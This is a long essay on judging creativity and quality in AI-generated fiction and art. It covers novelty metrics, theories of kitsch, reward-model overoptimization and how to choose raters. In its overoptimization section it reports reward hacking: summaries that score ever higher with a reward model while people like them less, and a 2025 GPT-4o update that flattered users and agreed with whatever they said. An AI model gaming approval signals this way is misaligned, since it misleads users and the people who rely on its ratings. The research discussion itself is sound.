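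The philosopher Berys Gaut keeps the value condition and adds that creativity requires agency, so movements in the Earth's crust aren't creative even when they produce a unique and beautiful diamond. For Gaut, a creative act needs a purpose, some understanding, and an ability to judge how well the work is going. In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner use examples from evolution to dispute that creativity requires an agent who deserves praise or blame.

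If Gaut is right and AI models lack agency, a model's story could be new, surprising and excellent without being creative. Readers couldn't tell from the story alone whether it was creative, just as they couldn't tell how much of an achievement it was to write. A company that wants to avoid the dispute can ask raters whether a story is original and whether it is good, without using the word "creative".

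### New compared with what?

Researchers can measure the novelty of a machine's output only by comparing it with a specified body of other work. A story about a lighthouse keeper who marries a seal might be the only one of its kind among a thousand chatbot stories, but Scottish folklore has many stories of seals who marry people.

The most common measure of a text's novelty is the share of its short word sequences that don't appear in a set of reference texts. For example, a six-word sentence contains three sequences of four consecutive words, so if one of them appears nowhere in the reference texts, the sentence's novelty is one third. Researchers often use a model's training data as the reference to check whether the model is copying. But the measure only compares wording, so it counts an old plot retold in new phrases as novel and may miss a new plot written in common phrases.

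*GENIE* (2026) measures the novelty of content instead. For each writing prompt, a model generates questions about features such as plot, setting and style. It then answers them for the story under test and for a population of other stories, in this case 3,404 stories by 21 models. The more a story's answers differ from the population's, the more novel it is on that feature. Changing one feature of a story changed its score on that feature, but paraphrasing the story made no significant difference. The researchers deliberately score each feature separately and leave value out.

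The choice of reference texts may explain some contradictory findings. According to *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), one study of word sequences found that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and that training models to suit human preferences lowered their scores. Another found that such training raised novelty above the average human level. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found an increase in novelty, and suggests that the first study's result differed because it compared outputs with a large collection of internet text rather than with each model's own training data.

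Novel wording is also a weak guide to what good readers find creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers closely read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI models. They made 8,618 judgments about whether an expression was original and whether it made sense, both alone and in context. For the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording, about 91% of judgments did not count the expression as creative. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", for example, had novel wording but failed in context. One of the 26 writers did find "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative, though its human author used very ordinary sequences of words.

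Although the measure fails 91% of the time, it still does better than picking expressions at random, because expressions were judged original only about 7% of the time. It fails mainly because most expressions in any story aren't meant to stand out.

### Scoring novelty and quality together

Padmakumar and colleagues measured originality as the share of unseen word sequences in an output, then combined it with a quality score from GPT-4o using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). This gives a low result when either score is low. An output with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18, while one with 0.5 for each gets 0.5. They tested five small models on 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a simple story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with household objects.

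When scored on runs of five words, the best model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, beat the reference lines of poetry by 0.59 to 0.36. Its quality score was almost the same as theirs, but its wording was about twice as original. On the practical problems it lost by 0.56 to 0.73, mainly because its solutions were worse. Making a model choose less likely words increased originality, but beyond a point the loss of quality outweighed the gain.

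The poetry result depends on the criteria GPT-4o used to score quality. It gave points for following the instruction, using the requested literary device correctly, coherence and grammar, and a dull line can meet all of these criteria. Its poetry scores had a reasonable correlation with human ratings (0.61), but other judges might have preferred the reference lines by a wide margin.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, define creativity as novelty times quality. They measured novelty against the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020, and scored the quality of writing with a reward model. Across 26 models and 15 benchmarks, they found that tests of creativity use more unusual prompts, or call for more unusual outputs, than ordinary tests do. They then tried ten methods of making models more creative on models with 7 to 8 billion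 parameters. The last column here multiplies their average scores, which gives only a rough idea of the combined result:

| Method | Novelty | Quality | Novelty × quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.447 | 0.506 | 0.226 |
| Barring very unlikely words | 0.374 | 0.565 | 0.211 |
| Prompting for many ideas, then narrowing them | 0.517 | 0.481 | 0.249 |
| Doubling the randomness of word choice | 0.610 | 0.222 | 0.135 |

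By this calculation, only the prompt for many ideas scores higher than the unmodified model, and it would have scored slightly lower if a different judge had rated its quality at 0.43 instead of 0.481. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the judge of quality, and that a different reference collection could change what counts as novel.

Human ratings show a similar trade-off. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), more original ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.49). The trade-off doesn't always hold, however. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) found that people rated AI models' ideas as both more original and more useful than human ideas, though less feasible. Padmakumar and colleagues also found that larger models usually did better on their combined score, so a better writer can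 apparently improve on both.

### Whose surprise?

Suppose a chatbot gives a thousand users the same ghost story, in which the narrator turns out to be dead. The ending was highly probable for the model. It may still surprise most of the users, because each sees the story only once, though it would surprise nobody who knows the genre. Simonton's p and v describe the creator's mind, so they don't measure whether the ending surprises a reader or is new to the field.

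Researchers often measure how surprising a text is to a model by its perplexity, which is higher when the words are harder for the model to predict. But a sentence made of ordinary words, such as "She had been dead for years", can still surprise a reader. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested several automatic measures on 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by AI models. Readers rated stories with higher perplexity slightly lower on most dimensions. The Creativity Index, a measure of novel wording, correlated at only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

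When a model was asked directly how surprising each human-written story was, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.01 with readers' ratings. The model gave nearly every story close to full marks, which leaves little room for a correlation. That can't fully explain the result, because its ratings for elaboration were even closer to full marks and had a correlation of 0.31 with readers' ratings. Readers also tended to rate surprising stories as more creative, but the model's ratings of surprise and creativity were unrelated.

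The kind of surprise that matters depends on what the ratings are for. A reader who wants one good ghost story needs an ending she doesn't expect, while an editor looking for original work needs one that is new to the field. Some surprises also require knowledge from the reader. A poem without metre can shock only people who expect poems to have it, so an inexperienced reader may miss the transformation that Boden considers the deepest kind of creativity.

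### Valid proofs and human understanding

In 2026, AI models proved several famous mathematical conjectures, and proof checkers confirmed that many of the proofs were valid. These results were correct and new to history. Yet in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

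The Fields medallist Terence Tao has urged mathematicians to be more aware of the broader goals of their subject, and not only those that computers can achieve efficiently (Simons Foundation, *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference*, 2026). William Thurston expressed the same view earlier, saying that what mathematicians produce is human understanding (cited in Collas, 2026).

A proof's validity therefore determines only part of u in Simonton's formula. Mathematicians might assess more of it by checking whether they can explain the proof to students or use its method on other problems, but they may still disagree about whether a long, unreadable proof was worth having.

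## Kitsch and what happens when work is optimized for approval

The mathematicians complained that a company can hit a target without achieving the purpose it was chosen for. Critics have long said something similar about art that aims at approval. They call work that pleases easily and offers little else *kitsch*. According to *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019), artists and dealers in Munich began using the word for cheap pictures in the late 1860s. If people can love such work and be wrong about how good it is, a model trained on their approval may learn to produce it.

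### A dog at a coffin

In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939), Greenberg blamed kitsch on industry and mass literacy, which had given a large urban public the leisure to want culture but not the training to enjoy difficult art. He wrote that the avant-garde imitates the processes of art, while kitsch imitates its effects. He imagined a Russian peasant choosing between a Picasso and a battle scene by the realist painter Ilya Repin. The peasant prefers the Repin because he recognises everything in it and feels the drama at once, whereas the Picasso takes effort to enjoy.

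Greenberg's phrase "imitates its effects" is a fair description of what a generator learns when its only reward is the raters' response. It's a poor definition of kitsch, though, since nearly every artist wants to affect people. Greenberg later thought he had worked out the definition badly, and he admitted that Repin never painted a battle scene. His essay had political targets as well as artistic ones. *Clement Greenberg and the Politics of the Avant-Garde in His Early Writings* (Sakai, 2026) connects it with the magazine *Partisan Review*'s opposition to Stalinist cultural policy.

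The philosopher Tomáš Kulka gave a more exact definition. According to Kulka, in *Kitsch and Art*, a picture is kitsch if it meets three conditions:

1. Its subject is charged with stock emotions that people feel without reflecting.
2. People can identify the subject instantly and effortlessly.
3. The picture doesn't substantially enrich our associations with the subject.

Kitsch Architecture's *Kitsch and Its Object (T. Kulka) I* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Kulka imagines advising a competent painter who needs to sell a kitsch picture. He recommends painting a fluffy kitten rather than a washing machine, because even a bad painting of a washing machine won't be kitsch, while it takes some ingenuity to paint a kitten that isn't.

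Edwin Landseer's *The Old Shepherd's Chief Mourner* (1837) is a good test of the definition. It shows a dog in a bare room, resting its head on its master's coffin. The subject is obviously emotional, and Kulka lists sad, faithful old dogs among typical kitsch subjects. Anyone can see what is going on. According to the Victoria and Albert Museum, the picture appealed to all sections of Victorian society and sold widely as an engraving.

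It is harder to say whether the picture adds anything to what people already associate with loyal dogs. The critic John Ruskin thought it did. Lancaster University's *The Old Shepherd's Chief Mourner* quotes his praise of Landseer for explaining the souls of animals "in modes hitherto unfelt and unexampled". Ruskin also pointed out details that a hurried viewer would miss. The dog's paws have dragged the blanket out of place, and a pair of spectacles marks where the shepherd last closed his Bible. These details show how the man lived and how alone he was, which a picture of any sad dog wouldn't. So the painting isn't kitsch on Kulka's definition, but it's a close call, and someone who has seen hundreds of later pictures of devoted dogs may get nothing new from it.

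Ortlieb and Carbon accept that the answer can vary with the viewer. A garden gnome may enrich the associations of a child who has never seen one, and Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss*, once daring, now decorates coffee mugs. They would exclude Landseer's picture for a different reason, because they think kitsch avoids death and other painful subjects. That seems too strict, since it would also exclude the weeping children and sad clowns on Kulka's list. In any case, raters would need taste only for the third condition.

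### The gull chick and the striped rod

Animals, too, can respond more strongly to an imitation than to the real thing. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head. Some songbirds preferred a dummy egg so large that they kept sliding off it. Biologists call such exaggerated objects *supernormal stimuli*.

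In *The Science of Art*, Ramachandran and Hirstein extend the idea to art, starting from an effect called peak shift. A rat that has learned to choose a rectangle over a square responds even more strongly to a rectangle longer and thinner than the one it trained on. A caricaturist does something similar by finding how Richard Nixon's face differs from the average face and exaggerating the differences. They think the sculptor of an Indian bronze of the goddess Parvati exaggerated the female figure in the same way, and that Van Gogh may have done it to the colour of sunflowers. They write that "all art is caricature", though they add that this isn't literally true.

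Ramachandran's theory of art often doesn't hold even roughly. Mangan, in *It Don't Mean a Thing If It Ain't Got That Swing*, points out that Vermeer's paintings are moving without being distorted, and that distortion alone doesn't make good art, since we don't decorate our homes with fun-house mirrors. *Concerning 'The Science of Art'* (2000) objects that few of the works in any great museum fit the proposed laws. The philosopher John Hyman complains in *Art and Neuroscience* that Ramachandran says brain imaging could test the theory but doesn't explain what results it predicts. The Indian tradition from which Ramachandran takes the idea of capturing a thing's essence may not support him either. According to *Neuroscience and Hindu Aesthetics*, its classical texts treat audiences as active co-creators, not as people whose neurons are simply triggered by a sculptor.

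Ramachandran and Hirstein concede that their laws can't yet separate the "tacky" art in business lobbies from genuine art. This limitation is serious here because exaggeration could explain why people like both. They suggest that if gulls had an art gallery, they would hang the striped stick in it as a masterpiece.

The comparison with gulls also doesn't show that enjoying kitsch is a mistake. Pecking is for getting food, and the rod provides none, so the chick is mistaken whatever it prefers. But someone who enjoys a painting of a kitten seems to get what they wanted from it. To show that this person is mistaken too, a critic would have to say what purpose enjoying pictures serves beyond the enjoyment itself.

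### America's most wanted painting

In 1994 the Russian émigré artists Vitaly Komar and Alex Melamid hired a market research firm to find out what a true "people's art" would look like, according to the art foundation Dia's *Director's Introduction to The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web*. The firm asked Americans about their favourite colours, subjects and sizes. Image Object Text's *What would you choose?* (2012) reports that 49% of 1,001 people preferred lakes, rivers or oceans, and that the favourite size was about that of a dishwasher. The artists then painted *America's Most Wanted*, a lakeside landscape of that size with deer, ordinary people and George Washington. They later did the same for thirteen other countries and for users of the Web, according to the University Art Museum, which exhibited the series.

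The artists had expected American taste to be diverse, and Komar was struck by how much conformity the poll revealed, ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book* reports. But a picture that contains what most people want may still please hardly anyone. Suppose three people have these favourite pictures:

- Ann wants a lake and deer, without Washington.
- Ben wants a lake and Washington, without deer.
- Cara wants deer and Washington, without a lake.

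Suppose three people all hate clutter, and each wants a different two of three possible elements in a picture. Two out of three want each element, so a poll about one element at a time will recommend a picture with all three. But each person gives their favourite picture 10 points, either of the other two-element pictures 6, and the picture with everything 3. All three would therefore prefer any of the two-element pictures to the one the poll recommends. The poll recorded every answer correctly, but it didn't include a question about how the elements would look together.

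The artist Seemel thinks this is roughly what happened, and that the real paintings followed everyone's taste but inspire few individuals, though this is one artist's impression and not a second poll. Komar and Melamid had made their names as satirists, so they may not have been trying to paint the best picture that fitted the answers. Their project is a good warning against adding up preferences for separate features, as some rubrics do. It isn't evidence against asking people to compare whole works, because a company that showed Ann, Ben and Cara finished pictures would have learned that nobody liked the cluttered one.

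### The best of a hundred

Comparing whole works has a different problem, which appears when a company picks the most approved of many. Suppose a story's approval is its quality plus an independent error, such as a boost from a catchy title. Suppose also that quality and error both follow bell curves with an average of zero, and that the variance is 1 for quality and 3 for error. The variance of approval is then 1 + 3 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2.

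The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The most approved of 100 stories will therefore score about 2.5 × 2 = 5.0 for approval. But quality supplies only a quarter of the variance in approval, so on average it supplies only a quarter of any story's lead:

expected quality = approval × 1/(1 + 3)

The winner's quality is then only about 1.25, and the other 3.75 points are luck. Someone who could see quality directly would have picked a story with a quality of about 2.5.

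Quality still rises, however, and keeps rising with more stories to choose from. It falls only if the features that win approval also damage the work. Suppose the extra approval comes from sentimentality instead of luck, and each point gained this way lowers the story's quality by half a point. The winner now has about 1.25 points of craft and 3.75 of sentimentality, so its quality is 1.25 − 1.88, or about −0.63, which is worse than a story picked at random.

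| Stories to choose from | Winner's approval | Winner's quality if the rest is luck | Winner's quality if the rest does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 1.93 | −0.96 |

In this example, selection lowers quality whenever each point of sentimentality reduces it by more than a third of a point. If the errors are random and differ from rater to rater, averaging twelve raters' scores cuts the error variance from 3 to 0.25 and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 2.24. Averaging won't help if all twelve raters have the same weakness for sentimentality.

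A little sentimentality may also improve a story while a lot ruins it, in which case quality would rise at first and then fall as more was added.

### Training too hard on a reward model

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly (*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*). At first, people liked the summaries better. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's opinion of the summaries fell.

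Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every step would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in their place and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then selected or trained outputs to please the smaller models and checked what the gold model thought. When they picked the best of n outputs, the gold score followed this formula closely:

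R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen outputs differ from what the generator normally writes, α is how fast the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. If β were zero, the score would never decline, much like quality in the example where errors are luck.

More recent work has found similar problems in pictures and prose. The POLARIS models' purple prose is an example from fiction. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., 2025) trained an image generator using a reward model of people's preferences. Without a penalty for moving away from the original generator, its pictures for a given prompt became much less varied. A suitable penalty largely prevented this, so over-optimization isn't inevitable.

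In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early tests with users looked good, but after the release many people complained that the model flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### If approval is quality, can there be too much of it?

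These researchers all compared one kind of approval with another. Stiennon and colleagues compared a reward model's scores with people's preferences, Gao and colleagues compared small reward models with a large one, and OpenAI compared users' quick ratings with their later complaints. Someone who thinks actual audiences determine quality can therefore accept all of this evidence. A reward model only predicts approval, so work can score well on it without pleasing the audience.

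But on this theory, a work by definition can't be optimized too much for the approval that constitutes quality. In the example of the hundred stories, the winner's quality would be 5.0, the same as its approval, and there would be no error to subtract. If a sentimental story wins because readers love sentimentality, then sentimentality makes it better. An audience theorist who wants to avoid this conclusion has to say that some of the audience's approval doesn't count.

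One option is to count only approval that survives repetition, since people may tire of easy pleasures, as they did of Kinkade's cottages. This works well for a reader who asks the same chatbot for many stories. Suppose a story with a twist ending earns 8 points from a reader new to the trick, and a point less each time the chatbot repeats it, while a more varied set of stories earns a steady 6. New readers will always vote for the twist, but over ten stories a regular reader would get 35 points from the twists and 60 from the varied set. The audience theorist can explain this failure in terms of enjoyment alone. However, repetition is a bad test of a single work. A detective story may be excellent and hardly worth rereading, while some people enjoy the same sentimental Christmas songs for fifty years.

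The theorist could instead count what people approve of on reflection. Users of GPT-4o enjoyed its compliments and then resented them, and a reader may feel cheated by a story that made them cry. But people can also regret a pleasure because they are ashamed of it, like the student who has learned to be embarrassed by a waltz. If the theorist counts only regrets that come from understanding the work better, the standard becomes the approval of a good judge rather than of the actual audience.

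Reflection may not count against kitsch. In *The Antinomy of Kitsch*, Schmalzried (2024) recounts the novelist Milan Kundera's remark that kitsch makes us shed two tears. We shed the first because it is nice to see children running on the grass, and the second because it is nice to be moved by them along with all mankind. The second tear involves reflection, and it makes the viewer more pleased with the picture.

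If the theorist appeals to later audiences, today's audience can be wrong, as the theorist needs. Readers in 2126 may find our favourite stories as cloying as many people now find Victorian pictures of dogs. But a company can't collect those readers' ratings, and their taste may depend on what they grew up reading. If most of those books come from generators trained on today's approval, later readers may approve of such writing because they grew up with it. The theorist could exclude readers whose taste the generators had shaped, but something has shaped every reader's taste, so this again requires a view about which influences make people better judges.

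On each of these replies, a company can optimize too much for some kinds of approval, such as a first reader's vote, but not for the kind the theorist finally settles on. If everyone went on loving a sentimental picture after a lifetime of looking at and thinking about it, an audience theorist would have to call it good. Defenders of kitsch might say that this is simply true, and it is much easier to accept than the claim that whatever wins a quick vote is good.

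### In defence of kitsch

Schmalzried thinks critics go wrong by treating kitsch as failed art. Much of it consists of things nobody was judging as art, such as coffee mugs, Christmas baubles and wedding dresses. Schmalzried defines kitsch as something whose main function is to let a large number of people enjoy their own emotions. Many people knowingly enjoy kitsch, and not always ironically. A novel by Thomas Mann can contain kitschy passages without being kitsch, because giving readers this easy pleasure isn't its main function.

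People may also have good reasons to want what kitsch offers. Ortlieb and Carbon suggest that we look for challenging art when we feel secure and for familiar, comforting things when we feel vulnerable. They cite preliminary evidence that people found decorative objects less kitschy after imagining a threat to their lives. If this is right, someone who wanted Kafka last month and wants a gentle story after a funeral has different needs rather than worse taste.

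The charge of snobbery also has some merit. Ortlieb and Carbon (2018) accuse modern aesthetics of an elitist disregard for effortless emotional pleasure, and Bourdieu thought that educated people reject whatever is easy partly because anyone can enjoy it. Greenberg seems open to the charge because he was so confident about what a peasant would see in a painting that didn't exist. A critic whose only objection to a picture is that it is easy to like hasn't given a reason to think it is bad.

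But some complaints about kitsch have nothing to do with status. Someone who wants a comforting story can still find one stale, and a poem for a grandmother's funeral is better if it is recognisably about her than if it would suit any grandmother. Kulka's requirement that good work enrich our associations with its subject makes sense here even for people with no interest in the avant-garde. Someone other than the audience can also benefit from the approval that flattering or sentimental work wins. Schmalzried notes that kitsch can serve as propaganda, and that one variety appeals to patriotism and the desire for revenge instead of tenderness.

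A company can train a model to write sentimental stories for people who want them without making a mistake about quality. But it has a problem if raters' fondness for sentimentality leads the model to put a tearful reunion in every story, even when the reader asked for a frightening one.

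## What each account implies for choosing raters

Deciding whether a rater's fondness for tearful reunions is a mistake requires first deciding who the raters should be. The accounts of taste lead to different decisions, which are easiest to compare on a single set of ratings, invented for this example.

### Two ghost stories

A company has two ghost stories written for the same prompt. Three groups of people choose the better one without knowing who wrote either:

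| Group | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 critics | 7 | 3 |
| 100 general readers | 38 | 62 |
| 20 regular readers of ghost stories | 5 | 15 |

The company then tells the critics that an AI model wrote A and a person wrote B. Only four of them still prefer A.

B leads 80 to 50 in total first choices, but this lead depends on how many critics and general readers the company hired. If it had hired 100 critics and they had split in the same proportion, A would have won 113 to 107. The critics' majority is also weak evidence of what critics in general prefer. If ten critics chose by flipping coins, A would get at least seven votes about 17% of the time. If the general readers did the same, B would get a majority as large as its actual one less than 1% of the time.

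A Humean would ask which of these people are good judges. The critics who have read widely are the obvious choice, which would make the label A. But Hume thought practice improves taste in a particular art, so if the critics mostly review literary novels, the regular readers of ghost stories may be better qualified. If those readers also did well at spotting planted faults, the label would be B. The critics' 7 to 3 split is hardly a joint verdict, so a Humean would also want to know why three of them preferred B. They may have made a mistake, such as missing a clue in A, or they may just have a blameless preference for gentler ghosts. The critics who abandoned A when they learned who wrote it look prejudiced, so a Humean would probably keep their first answers.

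A Kantian would refuse to give a label, because no number of votes can prove a story beautiful. Kant also described something like the critics' change of mind. An innkeeper hid a boy in the bushes to imitate a nightingale with a reed, and guests who had loved the song couldn't bear it once they discovered the trick. Kant thought they had taken an interest in the song as part of nature. The critics may similarly have lost interest in a machine's story without misjudging its beauty.

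For an audience theorist, the label is B if the company writes for the general public, and more clearly B if it writes for people who love ghost stories. The company should also record the 62% as well as the win. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that when ratings are evidence of what a population prefers, the spread of opinion is part of what the company wants to measure. However, the story's real readers may know that an AI wrote A, and so far the company has told only the critics.

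A realist treats the votes as evidence, of unknown reliability, about which story is better. If each critic independently picks the better story 70% of the time, every vote in A's lead multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, so a four-vote lead gives odds of about 30 to 1. If general readers are right 55% of the time, their 24-vote lead for B gives odds of about 123 to 1 in the other direction, so B is probably better. If their preferences are unrelated to quality, their votes provide no evidence and A is still probably better. The label therefore depends on whether readers are right 50% or 55% of the time, which nobody has measured, and on the doubtful assumption that their errors are independent. A realist would withhold the label until someone had studied both stories closely.

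A relativist would record 130 labels, one for each person. The company could fit separate reward functions to people with different tastes, as it could when raters split between a funny story and a sad one. The company would still have to decide whether knowing the author is one of the favourable conditions for judging.

On an institutional account, the choice of raters depends on whose verdict has official standing. If the critics are a prize jury, A wins by 7 to 3, no matter how many readers object. If the prize's rules require authors to disclose their use of AI, B wins by 6 to 4. On Dickie's view, neither result would make a story good.

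Someone who thinks a story's origin affects its value would keep two labels, one for how the story reads and one for what its author achieved. The critics who changed their minds may have been right if they were judging the author's achievement. If they decided that the sentences were clumsier than they had thought, they were probably wrong, because the sentences hadn't changed.

Each account also leads to a different way of recruiting and instructing raters:

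| Account | Who rates | What raters know | How to combine verdicts | How to treat disagreement | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humean | Practised readers who pass tests of attention | The intended audience, but not the author | Joint verdict after rereading | Look for inexperience or bias, and accept differences of temperament | Missing a detail or judging from prejudice |
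| Kantian | Anyone with no stake in the result | The whole story, but no one else's verdict | No vote settles the matter | Ask people to judge again from everyone's standpoint | Mistaking a private liking for pleasure in beauty |
| Audience | A random sample of likely readers | Whatever those readers will know | The share who prefer each story | Report it as part of the result | A careless or insincere answer |
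| Realist | Whoever detects quality most reliably | Anything that makes them more accurate | Weight votes by accuracy | At least one side is wrong | Choosing the worse story |
| Relativist | Each person the model will write for | What that person needs to judge well | Separately for each person or taste | Keep it | Misjudging one's own taste, for example when tired |
| Institutional | Juries, editors or critics with recognised standing | What the institution's rules allow | The institution's own procedure | Let the procedure settle it | Breaking the rules |
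| Origin counts | People who know the art's history and methods | Who made the work, and how | Separate scores for text and achievement | Check that everyone has the same facts about origin | Crediting an achievement that never happened |

A company may also have no theory of taste and just want its house style. Coyne calls this the extension model, because raters extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne mainly warns against mixing it with other models. If the company recruited 100 general readers to represent the public and then dismissed those who disagreed with its staff, the remaining readers would no longer represent the public.

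### When trained and general readers disagree

The invented split between critics and readers resembles a real one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers from leading creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The trained readers had written the human passages but never judged their own. When AI models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI's passage as better written was 0.13, compared with 1.82 for general readers, where 1 means no preference. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (0.41 compared with 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

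The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and both groups came to prefer the AI's passages, with an estimated 58% chance of choosing them for trained readers and 70% for general readers. A Humean and an audience theorist could often agree on a label for pairs like these, so a company should find out how often its groups of raters disagree before putting much effort into choosing between the theories.

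*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes interviews with 21 of the writers after they learned they had preferred AI passages. Some began to doubt their criteria for good writing, and many lost confidence in their judgment. Some decided that the purpose of writing lies more in process and intention than in the quality of the result. A Humean might call this an excuse for prejudice. Someone who thinks a work's origin matters might say the writers had noticed something they should have considered all along, and the interviews can't settle which view is right.

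### Learning from professional writers' edits

A company can also collect expert verdicts from the edits experts make. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their Writing Quality Reward Models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They assumed that the edited version was better, and each version also had a score from 1 to 10. They built their best model on ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and trained it both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to score a single paragraph.

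This model averaged 74.3% accuracy on five sets of pairs, but its results varied widely between sets. It reached 99.8% on one set that compared AI writing with human writing, but a commercial AI detector scored 100% on the same pairs, so a high score there doesn't require taste. Its accuracy was 67.3% where experts had judged pairs of human-written passages, and 51.0%, about the same as guessing, where a crowd had judged pairs of AI outputs.

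In a more direct test, the researchers had AI models write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, then produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random edit and the reward model's highest-scoring edit, with three writers ranking each set. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point.

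This is fairly good evidence that the model learned something about polishing prose. A Humean can approve of the editors because they have practice and point to particular faults. But an edit shows only that an expert preferred the revised paragraph to the original, which helps much less in choosing between two ghost stories with different plots.

The researchers later added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that creative writing students had published in prestigious magazines, each scored 7.5. These scores relied on the judgments of prize juries and magazine editors, so the project had become partly institutional. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Its median scores for AI models working from short prompts were between 4.8 and 6.6. It had trained on only five of the 50 authors, so it had learned more than a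 list of names, but its high scores for prize-winners aren't independent evidence that the juries were right.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on awards more openly. Chen and colleagues turned 403 award-winning designs into briefs, gave the briefs to six image generators, and had an AI judge score the results and the originals blind. Only ArtArk, whose name also appears on the benchmark's code repository, beat the award winners on average, and all six generators scored lower than the winners for originality. If winning an award were what made a design good, no generator could have beaten the winners, so Chen and colleagues are using awards as evidence of quality.

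Institutions don't always recognise the works they have honoured. Spangher and colleagues mention a 1975 experiment in which the publisher Houghton Mifflin rejected Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a National Book Award winner, when it arrived retyped under a pseudonym. The editors praised the writing in their rejection letter, so they may have doubted that the book would sell.

### Learning from story preferences

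Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, trained a reward model called StoryReward on about 100,000 pairs of stories, which they say capture real-world human preferences. The labels came from several places:

| Pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | The one with more readers or upvotes online | A similar but less popular story |
| About 30,000 | A story by a person | An AI rewrite with deliberate flaws, such as a worse ending |
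| About 10,000 | An AI continuation guided by the human author's version | An AI continuation without that guidance |
| The remaining 54,000 or so | Mostly an AI judge's choice between two AI stories | The other AI story |

Only about 6% of the labels record how popular a story was with readers, as LitBench's labels do. When the researchers replaced these pairs with more AI-written ones, accuracy on their own benchmark fell only from 75.0% to 73.9%. Replacing the flawed rewrites had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 69.9%. This could mean that StoryReward mainly learned to detect damaged writing, which is useful but different from predicting what readers like.

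In each of the benchmark's 1,133 items, a model has to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Students of English either picked the best story themselves or checked a pick already made. In 509 items, the researchers assumed that the one human-written story was the best, asked the students to confirm it, and dropped the cases in which the students were unsure. StoryReward scored 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o.

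Xia and colleagues also tested the Writing Quality model, which scored 24.0%. It had trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so it may work poorly on whole stories. Still, a company that chose a reward model because it was about 75% accurate at judging writing could end up with either of these two models, which would probably rank its stories very differently.

### Has training on ratings industrialised Hume's standard?

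Karim (2026) suggests in *Artificial Aesthetics* that training on human feedback combines the verdicts of many true judges, "effectively industrializing Hume's standard". The comparison has some merit, because Hume's standard was a joint verdict and raters who don't know who wrote a text can't favour their friends. But Karim presumes that the raters are experts, and ordinary raters often aren't.

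Hume considered true judges rare even in the most cultivated ages, so a company is unlikely to find thousands of them. In two 2022 projects that Coyne describes, OpenAI screened raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a cut-off of about 75%, while Anthropic chose crowd-workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Both methods are reasonable for training a general assistant, but neither selects people for practice in judging fiction, experience comparing many works, or delicacy of taste.

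Working conditions matter too. Hume wanted critics to have "a perfect serenity of mind" and to reread a work, which is hard for raters paid by the item. He also thought that many people who miss a fine stroke can enjoy it when someone points it out, which is how good critics persuade the public. Raters who work alone don't get this help, and averaging their votes won't reveal a merit that none of them noticed.

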